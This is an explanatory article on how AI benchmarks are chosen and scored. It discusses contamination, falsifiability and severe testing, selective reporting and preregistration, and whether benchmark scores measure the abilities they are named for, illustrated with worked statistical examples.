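# How AI benchmarks are chosen, and whether they test falsifiable claims

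## What a benchmark is and how a score becomes a claim

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Researchers report benchmark scores to show that a new method improves on older ones, and companies report them when they release a model. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, a term that covers any structured test of an AI system, including trials with human users and probing by experts.

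A reader can ask of any reported score which claims the people reporting it would have had to withdraw if it had been lower, and why they chose that benchmark over the many others available. Answering either question clearly requires knowing what the score measures directly and what readers infer beyond that.

### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Adoption here means repeated use by people who did not create the benchmark. Distinguishing adoption from the test itself is useful because a test set can be complete even if nobody else uses it.

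The task is the problem that the system has to solve. Following the computational linguist David Schlangen, *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) separates the description of a task from the set of examples that represents it. In speech recognition, the description is turning an audio signal into a transcript, and the dataset is a particular collection of recordings with their transcripts. Researchers test systems only on the collection, but they usually name the benchmark after the description.

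A benchmark's items are its questions or problems. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark for language models, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the public records of software projects, and the system has to change the code to resolve each one.

Every item needs a reference answer or some other standard of correctness. For GPQA Diamond, this is the letter of the correct option. For SWE-bench Verified, it is a suite of software tests. The AI company Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Questions and reference answers can be faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, reports that the first version had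 an error rate of 43% in the three lower tiers and 40% in the top tier.

The scoring rule determines which outputs count as correct and combines the results into one number, usually the percentage of items answered correctly. Small details of the rule can change scores substantially. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would score 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, because the scorer gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a study in the philosophy of science, counts the leaderboard as one of a benchmark's four components, along with the problem, the dataset and the metric.

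### The parts of a run

To get a score from a benchmark, an evaluator picks a model to run on it, writes a prompt that presents each item, and chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public software packages that run GPQA Diamond. Each uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

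Many newer benchmarks let the model act as an agent that can search files, run code and take many steps before it finishes. The harness is the set of tools the model uses, the software that carries its commands to them and returns the results, the prompts, and any limits on time or computing. According to Anthropic, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Epoch AI reports that switching the agent software on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

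The number of attempts is also part of the result. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model has a 75% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't tell from a percentage alone which one it is.

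### Why unseen items allow an estimate

A score would be of little interest if it applied only to the items in the test. The holdout method lets researchers draw a wider conclusion. They split their data in two, build the model with one part and hold back the other for testing. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "anything goes on the training set"; researchers then rank the models by their results on the test set. A model can do perfectly on items it has already seen by storing their answers. Stored answers don't help with new items, so the model's success rate on the test set is evidence of how it would do on more new items.

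Freiesleben and Zezulka set the inference out formally. Let f be the model, and let the test have n items, each with an input xᵢ and a reference answer yᵢ. In the simplest case the function ℓ equals 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error is the average over the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An evaluator can compute a model's empirical error, which is its average error on the benchmark's items. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the items that the same source could have supplied. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the items are independent of the model, are a random sample from one population, and are numerous enough.

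The most obvious breach of independence is contamination, where test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. Language models train on text from across the web, where published benchmarks also circulate, so holding back part of a dataset no longer guarantees that the model has not seen it. Suppose that 60 of a benchmark's 200 questions had leaked and that a model reproduced all 60 answers. If it answered 172 questions correctly in total, its reported score would be 86%, but it would have answered only 112 of the 140 unseen questions correctly, or 80%. Evaluators try to prevent contamination by restricting access to test items. The US standards institute NIST (2026) has launched a programme that tests models on blind data inside a closed environment, and Epoch AI puts a CAPTCHA in front of its logs of model outputs so that web crawlers cannot collect the questions.

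Contamination happens during training, but an agent can also gain an advantage by looking up answers on the web during the test. Evaluators can often prevent this by cutting off its internet access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators.

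Independence can also weaken without any leak. Researchers who try many versions of a model on the same items and keep the best-scoring one have fitted the model to those items by selection. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon. If enough colours of jelly bean are tested for a link with acne, one will eventually show a statistically significant correlation. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, some reuse is tolerable, but the error margins may widen a good deal, and a reliable estimate then takes more items.

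Random sampling is harder to check. Benchmark authors usually write or collect items and then drop those they find unsuitable, so "items of the same kind" has to mean items that the same procedure would have produced. Scores can depend a lot on that procedure. Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original collection method to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though the ranking of the models held. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the data. Overuse of the old test set does not explain it well, since newer and more accurate models lost less.

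The uncertainty of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions.

### From 172 correct answers to general intelligence

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 86% on Graduate Science Reasoning, an invented benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Readers may take this score as support for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. In this example, M is the same 172 correct answers for all four claims, and each stronger claim requires more assumptions.

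The most modest claim is that this model got 172 of these 200 questions right in this run. It assumes that the scorer works and that the run is reported accurately, and anyone with access to the model, the questions and the settings can check it. Such checks have found discrepancies. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI obtained a mean of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points, and attributed the gap to different settings. However, when Epoch AI compared several top models, it found no significant difference between the companies' GPQA scores and its own. A test with so few questions would miss a gap of a few points, so the comparison is evidence against large exaggerations but doesn't rule out smaller differences.

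A company makes a further claim when it says its model would do about as well on similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy involves the holdout conditions and a margin of error. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. For 172 right out of 200, this is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 81% to 91%. A rival model that scored 83% might well be as good on further questions. NIST finds pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized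 accuracy.

The next claim is that the model has the ability named in the title, graduate-level scientific reasoning. More questions of the same kind cannot establish this, because they may all let a model succeed in another way, such as by recalling textbook passages or eliminating implausible options. *Data and its (dis)contents*, again following Schlangen, requires that success on the task depend on capabilities that can be defined independently of the task and that carry over to other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this step into two parts. Performance should hold up on other benchmarks for the same ability, which is mainly an empirical matter. The questions and scoring rule should also capture what the ability consists in, which requires conceptual argument. The overall standard is construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the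 ability.

The most ambitious claim is that the result shows AI progressing towards general intelligence. A single score cannot show progress, so this claim requires comparing earlier and later systems tested under comparable conditions. It also assumes that scientific reasoning stands in for general intelligence. Raji and colleagues observe that researchers have cited rising scores on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs, as a sign of movement towards general-purpose AI. They attribute such readings partly to how communities use a benchmark and to the hype around it, even where its creators never promised a test of general intelligence. They argue that no benchmark defined by a dataset can adequately capture general-purpose abilities.

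Some of these claims are easier to refute than others. If a second run under the same settings gave 120 correct answers, the reported 86% would immediately be in doubt. But a company that had claimed its model could reason scientifically could still reply that the questions were faulty or the prompt was poor.

### Who chooses the benchmark

Benchmark authors make the first choices when they decide which items to collect and what to call the result. Raji and colleagues write that the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks look like "samples of convenience", which the developers built from whatever was easily available.

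Academic users then choose among the published benchmarks to test a method. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, machine learning researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. A researcher therefore has good reason to prefer a benchmark on which competing methods already have scores, whatever its other merits.

AI companies choose benchmarks for two audiences. Their own engineers need tests that catch faults during development, and Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. When companies announce a model to the public, they select which benchmarks to highlight, and the scores also serve as marketing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles.

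Independent evaluators, which include research organisations such as Epoch AI and government bodies such as NIST, use automated benchmarks partly for practical reasons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Epoch AI says it began with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, because they were convenient to run, often used by others and not yet saturated, meaning that the best systems' scores had not yet bunched near the ceiling. It does not list evidence that the questions measure a particular ability among these reasons, although it does favour rigorous evaluation and tasks of real economic value when it takes results from elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to document what each benchmark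 claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, and to read the items themselves where they can. It also counts earlier results by other people as a practical advantage because they help an evaluator check and interpret a new score, so a benchmark's existing use becomes a reason to use it again.

Index makers combine many benchmarks into a single figure, so they have to choose which benchmarks to include and how to put the scores on one scale. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero. The invented 86% on four-option questions would become (0.86 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 81%. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest, because the index is meant to capture the upper end of what each model can do. A user who runs the same model at ordinary settings may get noticeably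 worse results.

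## When a benchmark result can refute a claim

People can choose a benchmark because it is convenient, familiar or good publicity without saying which score would make them withdraw a claim. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim no experience could overturn does not belong to empirical science. He gives an example in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would contradict it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it is compatible with any weather. A falsifiable claim rules out some possible observation, and the more it rules out, the more information it gives about the world. Popper did not offer falsifiability as a standard of truth or meaning. An unfalsifiable claim about AI may make sense and may even be true, but no benchmark score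 can count against it.

Popper asked about refutation rather than proof because one counterexample can refute a universal statement, but no number of confirming examples can prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, however many white swans someone has seen. This inference is called modus tollens: if T implies P, and P is false, then T is false. If P is true, T may still be false, because P could be true for another reason.

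In *Science*, a lecture on the boundary between science and pseudoscience, Popper (1957) compares two theories. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the Sun would seem to shift slightly away from it, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. Photographs that definitely showed no shift would have refuted the theory. Alfred Adler's psychology traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, and it could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. In Adler's account, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions.

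Some statements about AI resemble Adler's theory more than Einstein's. If a company says its new model "shows signs of reasoning", its staff can present every right answer as a sign of reasoning and every wrong one as a sign that the work is unfinished.

### Three forms of claim

Whether a score can refute a claim depends first on the claim's logical form. If the claim is that some AI system can do a task, such as solving a particular open problem in mathematics, one success proves it, but no number of failures can refute it, because another system, or the same one with a better prompt, might still succeed. Such a claim can be made falsifiable by limiting which systems count and setting a deadline. For example, "Some publicly available system will score at least 90% on this benchmark by the end of 2027, without internet access" covers a finite set of systems, and anyone can check after the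 deadline whether it was wrong.

A benchmark result can refute the claim that no system of a certain kind can do X. Suppose a critic says that no language model can multiply two 20-digit numbers without a calculator. One correct product refutes this, since a model could hardly reach it by luck, but no number of failures proves it. If many serious attempts fail, the claim has what Popper called corroboration, which lasts only until a model succeeds. The critic has to say beforehand what counts as a language model, or else they could dismiss each success by saying that the system was really something else. A benchmark result can't refute the opposite claim, that some language model can do X.

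Most claims that people support with a benchmark are statistical, such as "this system answers at least 80% of questions of this kind correctly". Buchholz and Raidl (2022) point out in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that Popper's idea of falsification does not extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses. A system with a true accuracy of 80% could, with extremely bad luck, get every question wrong on a 200-question test. Because no score strictly contradicts the claim, testers have to agree on a rule for which scores would be improbable enough, if the claim were true, to count as refutations.

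Suppose the testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting the claim when the system's true accuracy is exactly 80%. Such a system gets 160 of 200 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7 questions. It gets 150 or fewer right about 5% of the time, so the testers should reject the claim if the system scores 150 or lower.

This rule detects large shortfalls much better than small ones. A system with a true accuracy of 70% would fail about 95% of the time, but one at 78% would fail only about 17%. Passing is therefore good evidence that a system's true accuracy is not far below 80%, but it does almost nothing to rule out an accuracy slightly below 80%. Testers who want to detect a 2-point shortfall need many more questions.

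### Where to put the blame for a low score

Suppose the system gets only 140 right. Under the rule, the testers should reject the claim, but its defenders can appeal to an argument named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine:

1. The claim does not imply any score by itself. It implies a score above 150, barring bad luck, only in combination with auxiliary assumptions: that the prompt was clear, the tools worked, the system had enough time and attempts, and the answer key was correct.
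2. The score was 140.
3. When several statements together imply something false, at least one of them is false.
4. Therefore either the claim is false or at least one auxiliary assumption is, and the score does not determine which.

Suppose a claim and a set of auxiliary assumptions together predict a benchmark score. If the actual score is different, it follows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. Buchholz and Raidl trace this idea to Duhem and quote Quine's bolder version, that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we are willing to change enough of our other beliefs.

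People defending a claim about AI can often point to real faults in a benchmark, such as the strict answer format that lowered Yi-34B-Chat's score on GPQA Diamond or the errors in the first version of FrontierMath.

People who predicted failure can also dispute a high score. If a critic claims that no language model can do graduate-level science, and a model then gets 172 of 200 questions right, the critic can reply that the questions had leaked into the training data or that the model used a shortcut, such as picking the longest option. Either explanation could be correct. The critic could also redefine graduate-level science to exclude multiple-choice questions, which is much harder to check.

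Popper admitted that people can always escape refutation by adding an assumption afterwards, changing a definition or refusing to accept the result. He did not think logic could stop them, so he proposed a rule of method under which scientists agree not to use these escapes and to expose their theories to refutation in every way they can.

The Duhem–Quine argument shows that a score alone cannot establish whether the claim or another assumption is wrong, but other evidence may. Testers can rerun the benchmark with different prompts, or pay experts to check the answer key without showing them the system's answers. If the prompt, the tools and the key are all sound, the claim is most likely wrong. Defenders who still reject the result should be able to say which assumption they think failed and how to check it.

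### Revisions that predict and revisions that only protect

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a reasonable revision from an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his account as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos stressed that observations depend on instruments and the theories behind them. Astronomers who use a telescope take its optics for granted, and AI evaluators similarly rely on a harness and scoring software. Falsification then becomes, on Buchholz and Raidl's reading, a research community's decision to reject a hypothesis, which is weaker than a logical disproof.

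Lakatos also allowed scientists to change their auxiliary assumptions after a bad result, as long as the change gives the theory more empirical content. In the passage reprinted as *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a theory as scientific only if it leads to the discovery of new facts its predecessor did not predict. A change that only reinterprets the bad result to remove the contradiction does not qualify.

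The company whose system got 140 questions right could blame the answer key and make a new prediction, that independent experts will find errors in the key for at least 30 of the 60 questions marked wrong, and for few of the others. If the experts found only two errors, the company would lose its excuse as well as its original claim. The company could instead protect its claim without predicting anything, by saying that these questions fail to bring out the system's real ability but not explaining how to recognise questions that would.

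The same standard applies to a critic who suspects that the benchmark's answers leaked into the model's training data. If the model memorised the answers, its score should fall on questions written after its training ended. A critic who correctly predicts this drop has learned something about the model. If the score holds up and the critic then demands another kind of question, that demand may be worth pursuing, but the critic should concede the original point.

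### How severe was the test?

A claim can also survive a test that it was never likely to fail. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) writes in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people retain it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives the formal definition she developed with the economist Aris Spanos. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well if it were false. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, argue that this is why a test's error rates matter when people draw conclusions from its results.

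We can use the invented score of 172 out of 200, or 86%, to test the claim that the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind exceeds 80%. The score agrees with the claim, but we also need to know how often a model would score below 86% if the claim were false. We calculate this for a true accuracy of exactly 80%, because a weaker model would score below 86% even more often. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. (It was 2.5 points in the earlier calculation, which used the observed 86% instead of the assumed 80%.) A score of 86% is a little more than two standard errors above 80%, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score lower about 98% of the time. If the test's assumptions hold, the claim has passed a severe test.

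The same score is a less severe test of a stronger claim. Suppose the claim were that true accuracy exceeds 85%. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would score below 86% only a little over 60% of the time, so the 172 correct answers would be weak evidence for the claim.

The 98% describes how reliably the test would have exposed a false claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Mayo treats being well tested and being probable as different goals. The figure also applies only to accuracy on similar questions. Mayo (2024) warns that a statistically significant result does not by itself establish a scientific conclusion. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, and *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of capability, criticizes evaluators for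 rarely saying what "capability" means.

*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for passing changes too. With a fixed severity threshold of 98%, about 2% of models with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would still pass, however many questions the testers added.

Contamination is a more serious problem for benchmarks. According to Mayo, the reasoning behind such figures depends on an audit of the test's assumptions, and one assumption here is that the model had not seen the questions. In the earlier example of 60 leaked questions, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, too low to satisfy the claim, would get 172 right on average. It would score below 172 only about 45% of the time, compared with 98% if no questions had leaked. If 120 questions had leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would also get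 172 right on average.

A critic can therefore reject the 98% score as evidence of the model's accuracy on new questions without proving contamination, as long as contamination could easily have produced the score and nobody has checked for it. Testing the model on questions it could not have seen would make the test severe again.

Evaluators can also look for success where there should be none, which researchers in other fields call a negative control. Economists studying a new law check whether its supposed effect was already present before the law took effect. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies the idea to algorithms that may be predicting the wrong thing, such as an admissions algorithm that predicts applicants' race or gender better than their success on the course. Its test compares how well the algorithm predicts each outcome. In the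 admissions example, the test established that the algorithm predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender. The result for race was inconclusive, because the test found no such difference but can miss a real one. Evaluators of a four-option multiple-choice benchmark could run a negative control by giving the model the answer options without the questions. If it scored well above 25%, they would know that it could find many of the answers without doing the science.

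### Choosing the claim after seeing the score

Popper wrote that a hypothesis can be tested "only after it has been advanced". The timing matters because it affects whether the claim could have failed, even though it doesn't change a result such as 172 correct answers. If a company looks at its results first and then announces only what they support, those results could not have refuted any of its announcements.

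Psychologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes several forms it may take in machine learning. Researchers may try many ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising one, or choose the performance measure or dataset after they know which makes their method look best. The paper quotes the psychologist Norbert Kerr's remark that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors into theory". A Type 1 error is a false positive, a chance result that looks like a real effect.

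If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 20 unrelated benchmarks with 200 questions each, it has just under a 2% chance of scoring 86% or more on any one of them, but about a 30% chance of doing so on at least one. If the company runs all 20 and announces only the best result, that result will look to readers like a severe test, even though the company had a good chance of finding one like it. Mayo (2026) argues more generally that flexible research methods make it easy to find impressive-looking effects that are spurious. A company that chooses a benchmark after noticing a promising score can still use it to test a claim, by stating the claim and then testing it again on new questions.

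Bell and Kampman report a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 54% admitted to HARKing and 67% to selective reporting. They suggest a similar survey of machine learning researchers, whose rates may differ.

Their main proposed remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly declare their hypotheses, experiments and planned analysis before running the experiments. For a claim about AI, the declaration would name the benchmark, the harness, the number of attempts and the score that would count as failure. Readers could then see whether a company had changed its plan or left out a benchmark with a disappointing result. Psychologists also use registered reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results.

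Preregistration would not show whether questions had leaked, and a company could run a benchmark privately before registering its prediction, so preregistration would help most when outsiders hold the questions. It is also awkward for some machine learning research, because researchers often search through many settings without being able to predict which will work. Bell and Kampman acknowledge a debate over whether preregistration suits such research. They suggest registering the search procedure itself, or doing exploratory experiments first and clearly separating them from the later test.

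Even a preregistered result holds only for the choices the researchers registered. Bell and Kampman therefore also recommend multiverse analysis, in which researchers report results for every reasonable combination of choices. If a model scores above 80% with one prompt and below 80% with nine equally reasonable ones, the researchers should report all ten scores.

Current practice falls short of these standards. Vranješ and Niggemann (2024), in *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research*, complain that some empirical machine learning studies do not make clear what would prove the proposed model wrong. They sampled 100 papers from a major AI conference in 2023 and looked at the methods in those that reported experiments. They list 11 methods that appeared in several papers, including comparison with existing systems, repeated runs and statistical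 testing. No paper used all 11, but not every experiment needs them all, which weakens this evidence of poor practice.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which four leading language models proposed research ideas in a six-part format built around the observation that would prove each idea wrong. Blinded judges compared 1,200 pairs of proposals, seeing each pair in both orders. The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 statistical resamplings of the data, and the differences came mainly from the quality of the proposed tests and measures rather than from fluent writing. The ranking suggests that judges can assess whether a proposal has a good test before anyone has a result, but it does not show which ideas are true.

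### Does engineering need hypotheses?

Many people who work on AI would object that this asks the wrong thing of them. Engineers try changes and keep those that work, and exploratory researchers look for behaviour that nobody could have predicted. Neither group has to begin with a hypothesis. Bell and Kampman themselves call machine learning fundamentally an applied discipline. Popper also partly supports the objection, since he thought there was no logical method for having new ideas and confined his rules to testing them.

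A team that discards models with low benchmark scores learns only which of its models does best on the benchmark. It hasn't tested whether the winner will do equally well on new problems, or whether the winner has the ability named in the benchmark's title. One could still argue that engineers who select models this way are practising falsification. Buchholz and Raidl make a version of this argument about the training of neural networks, in which an algorithm repeatedly rejects prediction rules that fit the data poorly in favour of more accurate ones. Discarding whole models is a similar process on a larger scale.

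The objection is sound for work inside the laboratory, where an engineer looking for faults can run any benchmark in any order without making a prediction first. It no longer holds when the company tells customers or regulators that the model can do something, because they will act on that as a general claim about its future behaviour. Bell and Kampman make a similar reply about deployed models, whose errors have real consequences, and say that clear hypotheses prevent developers from later changing what counts as success. The company can explore freely and still test its main claims afterwards on new questions.

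### A checklist for benchmark claims

A reader who meets a benchmark score in a paper or an announcement can ask four things about it.

1. What exactly is the claim? "This model answers more than 80% of new questions of this kind correctly" is specific enough to test. "This model reasons like a scientist" is not, until somebody says what it would rule out.
2. Which result would have counted as a failure? With 200 questions and a claim of more than 80%, the testers might treat 170 or more correct answers as support, 150 or fewer as refutation, and anything in between as undecided. Each cut-off carries a risk of error of about 5% for a model whose true accuracy is exactly 80%.
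3. When did the claimant fix the claim, the benchmark and the failing result? A public, dated statement from before the test is the best evidence. A prediction about future systems also needs a deadline.
4. Who checked the auxiliary assumptions, and how? After a low score, the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the answer key need checking. After a high score, the checks should cover leaked questions, shortcuts and the number of benchmarks and attempts that the company left out.

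## Whether a score measures the ability it is named for

Suppose the company with the invented score of 86% claims that its model "reasons like a scientist". A critic then changes the quantities in every question, and the score falls to 50%. The company can reply that the altered questions mostly test arithmetic. If the score had not fallen, the critic could have replied that the questions never required reasoning. Both replies are possible because nobody has stated the link between the construct (scientific reasoning) and the test (a set of multiple-choice questions).

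The company could link reasoning to the score by saying that a model that reasons its way to an answer uses a method that still works when the quantities change. The fall to 50% would then count against its claim. The company could drop the link and keep the claim, but it would then need another reason to treat the original 86% as a sign of reasoning.

### Validity as an argument

Philosophers disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to a particular interpretation of its scores. On the first account, a test is valid if the ability causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts compatible but use the second, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane. On that account, a benchmark can support one conclusion well and another badly, so nobody can certify it as valid once and for all.

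If a critic undermines one of the assumptions in the formula M ∧ A → I, the score no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Kane compares the argument linking the score and the conclusion to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails, even if the others are intact.

Freiesleben and Zezulka take over a procedure in four steps from psychological and educational testing:

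1. Define the inference, including the construct and how far the conclusion should reach.
2. State the conditions under which the scores would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

A researcher who narrows a claim after seeing the evidence openly gives up part of it and can test the smaller claim on new data. This distinguishes narrowing from the protective revision that Lakatos objected to, though the two can look alike.

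### From ImageNet to image classification

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to ImageNet. In the yearly ImageNet competition, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Computer vision researchers took this as progress in image classification generally, a conclusion that depends on three inferences.

Generalising to similar photographs relies on the holdout conditions. There are enough images, roughly 100 per class, but their independence from the models is less certain, because researchers adapted their models to results on the same images for years. The collection also excludes images whose labels the paid annotators disagreed about, so the remaining images may be clearer than ordinary photographs.

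*Extrapolating to other image tasks.* A 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image classification tasks and found that they ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute scores are much less stable than rankings, and can drop sharply when images are slightly corrupted.

Whether an ImageNet score supports conclusions about image classification in general depends on whether the benchmark captures what classifying an image involves. ImageNet's classes cover a wide range of objects, but the creators added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. Only one label counts as correct for each image, although about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. The competition partly made up for this by giving models five guesses, but this has odd results. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate,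 shovel, fan" count as correct, while "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as an error, even if the photograph shows a schnauzer sitting in a street.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of a model's absolute error rate on image classification. They think the scores are much better evidence of how models rank.

Drawing conclusions from low scores also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. According to Freiesleben and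 Zezulka, the low scores would support that conclusion only if the models were diverse enough, the dataset was large enough and the survey had recorded the relevant facts about each family. A critic who infers from low scores that language models cannot reason would need similar assumptions.

### How often benchmark papers make the argument

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The search began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each one, they recorded how it defined the ability being tested, which tasks and scoring it used, and what it claimed.

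Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. For example, a benchmark for "harmlessness" depends on a view of harm that other people may not share. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks for a similar ability. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

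Researchers often chose benchmark items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, all the items came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and a further 27.0% relied partly on such datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model would handle larger numbers. A benchmark built from AIME questions may therefore be misleading as a test of "mathematical reasoning", even if it fairly tests the ability to solve AIME problems.

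Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, though models do significantly worse on new questions of the same type, which suggests contamination. They are more doubtful that the scores are evidence of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's creators attribute the problems' difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score doesn't separate the two.

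The review has limits. Pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most importantly, it covers only what papers report, so a benchmark whose creators gave no evidence of validity may still be a good measure. Users of such a benchmark have to make the case for its validity themselves.

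### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two standards for using data to check whether a test measures its intended construct. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different constructs. For example, scores on a new depression questionnaire should correlate strongly with scores on established depression questionnaires and less strongly with scores on anxiety questionnaires.

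Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these standards to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias". No benchmark had a validated standard to compare it with, so they compared whole groups. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, leaving 48.

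Their main test ranks the models on each benchmark and correlates the rankings of every pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. If the labels are right, a reasoning benchmark should correlate strongly with other reasoning benchmarks and less with knowledge benchmarks.

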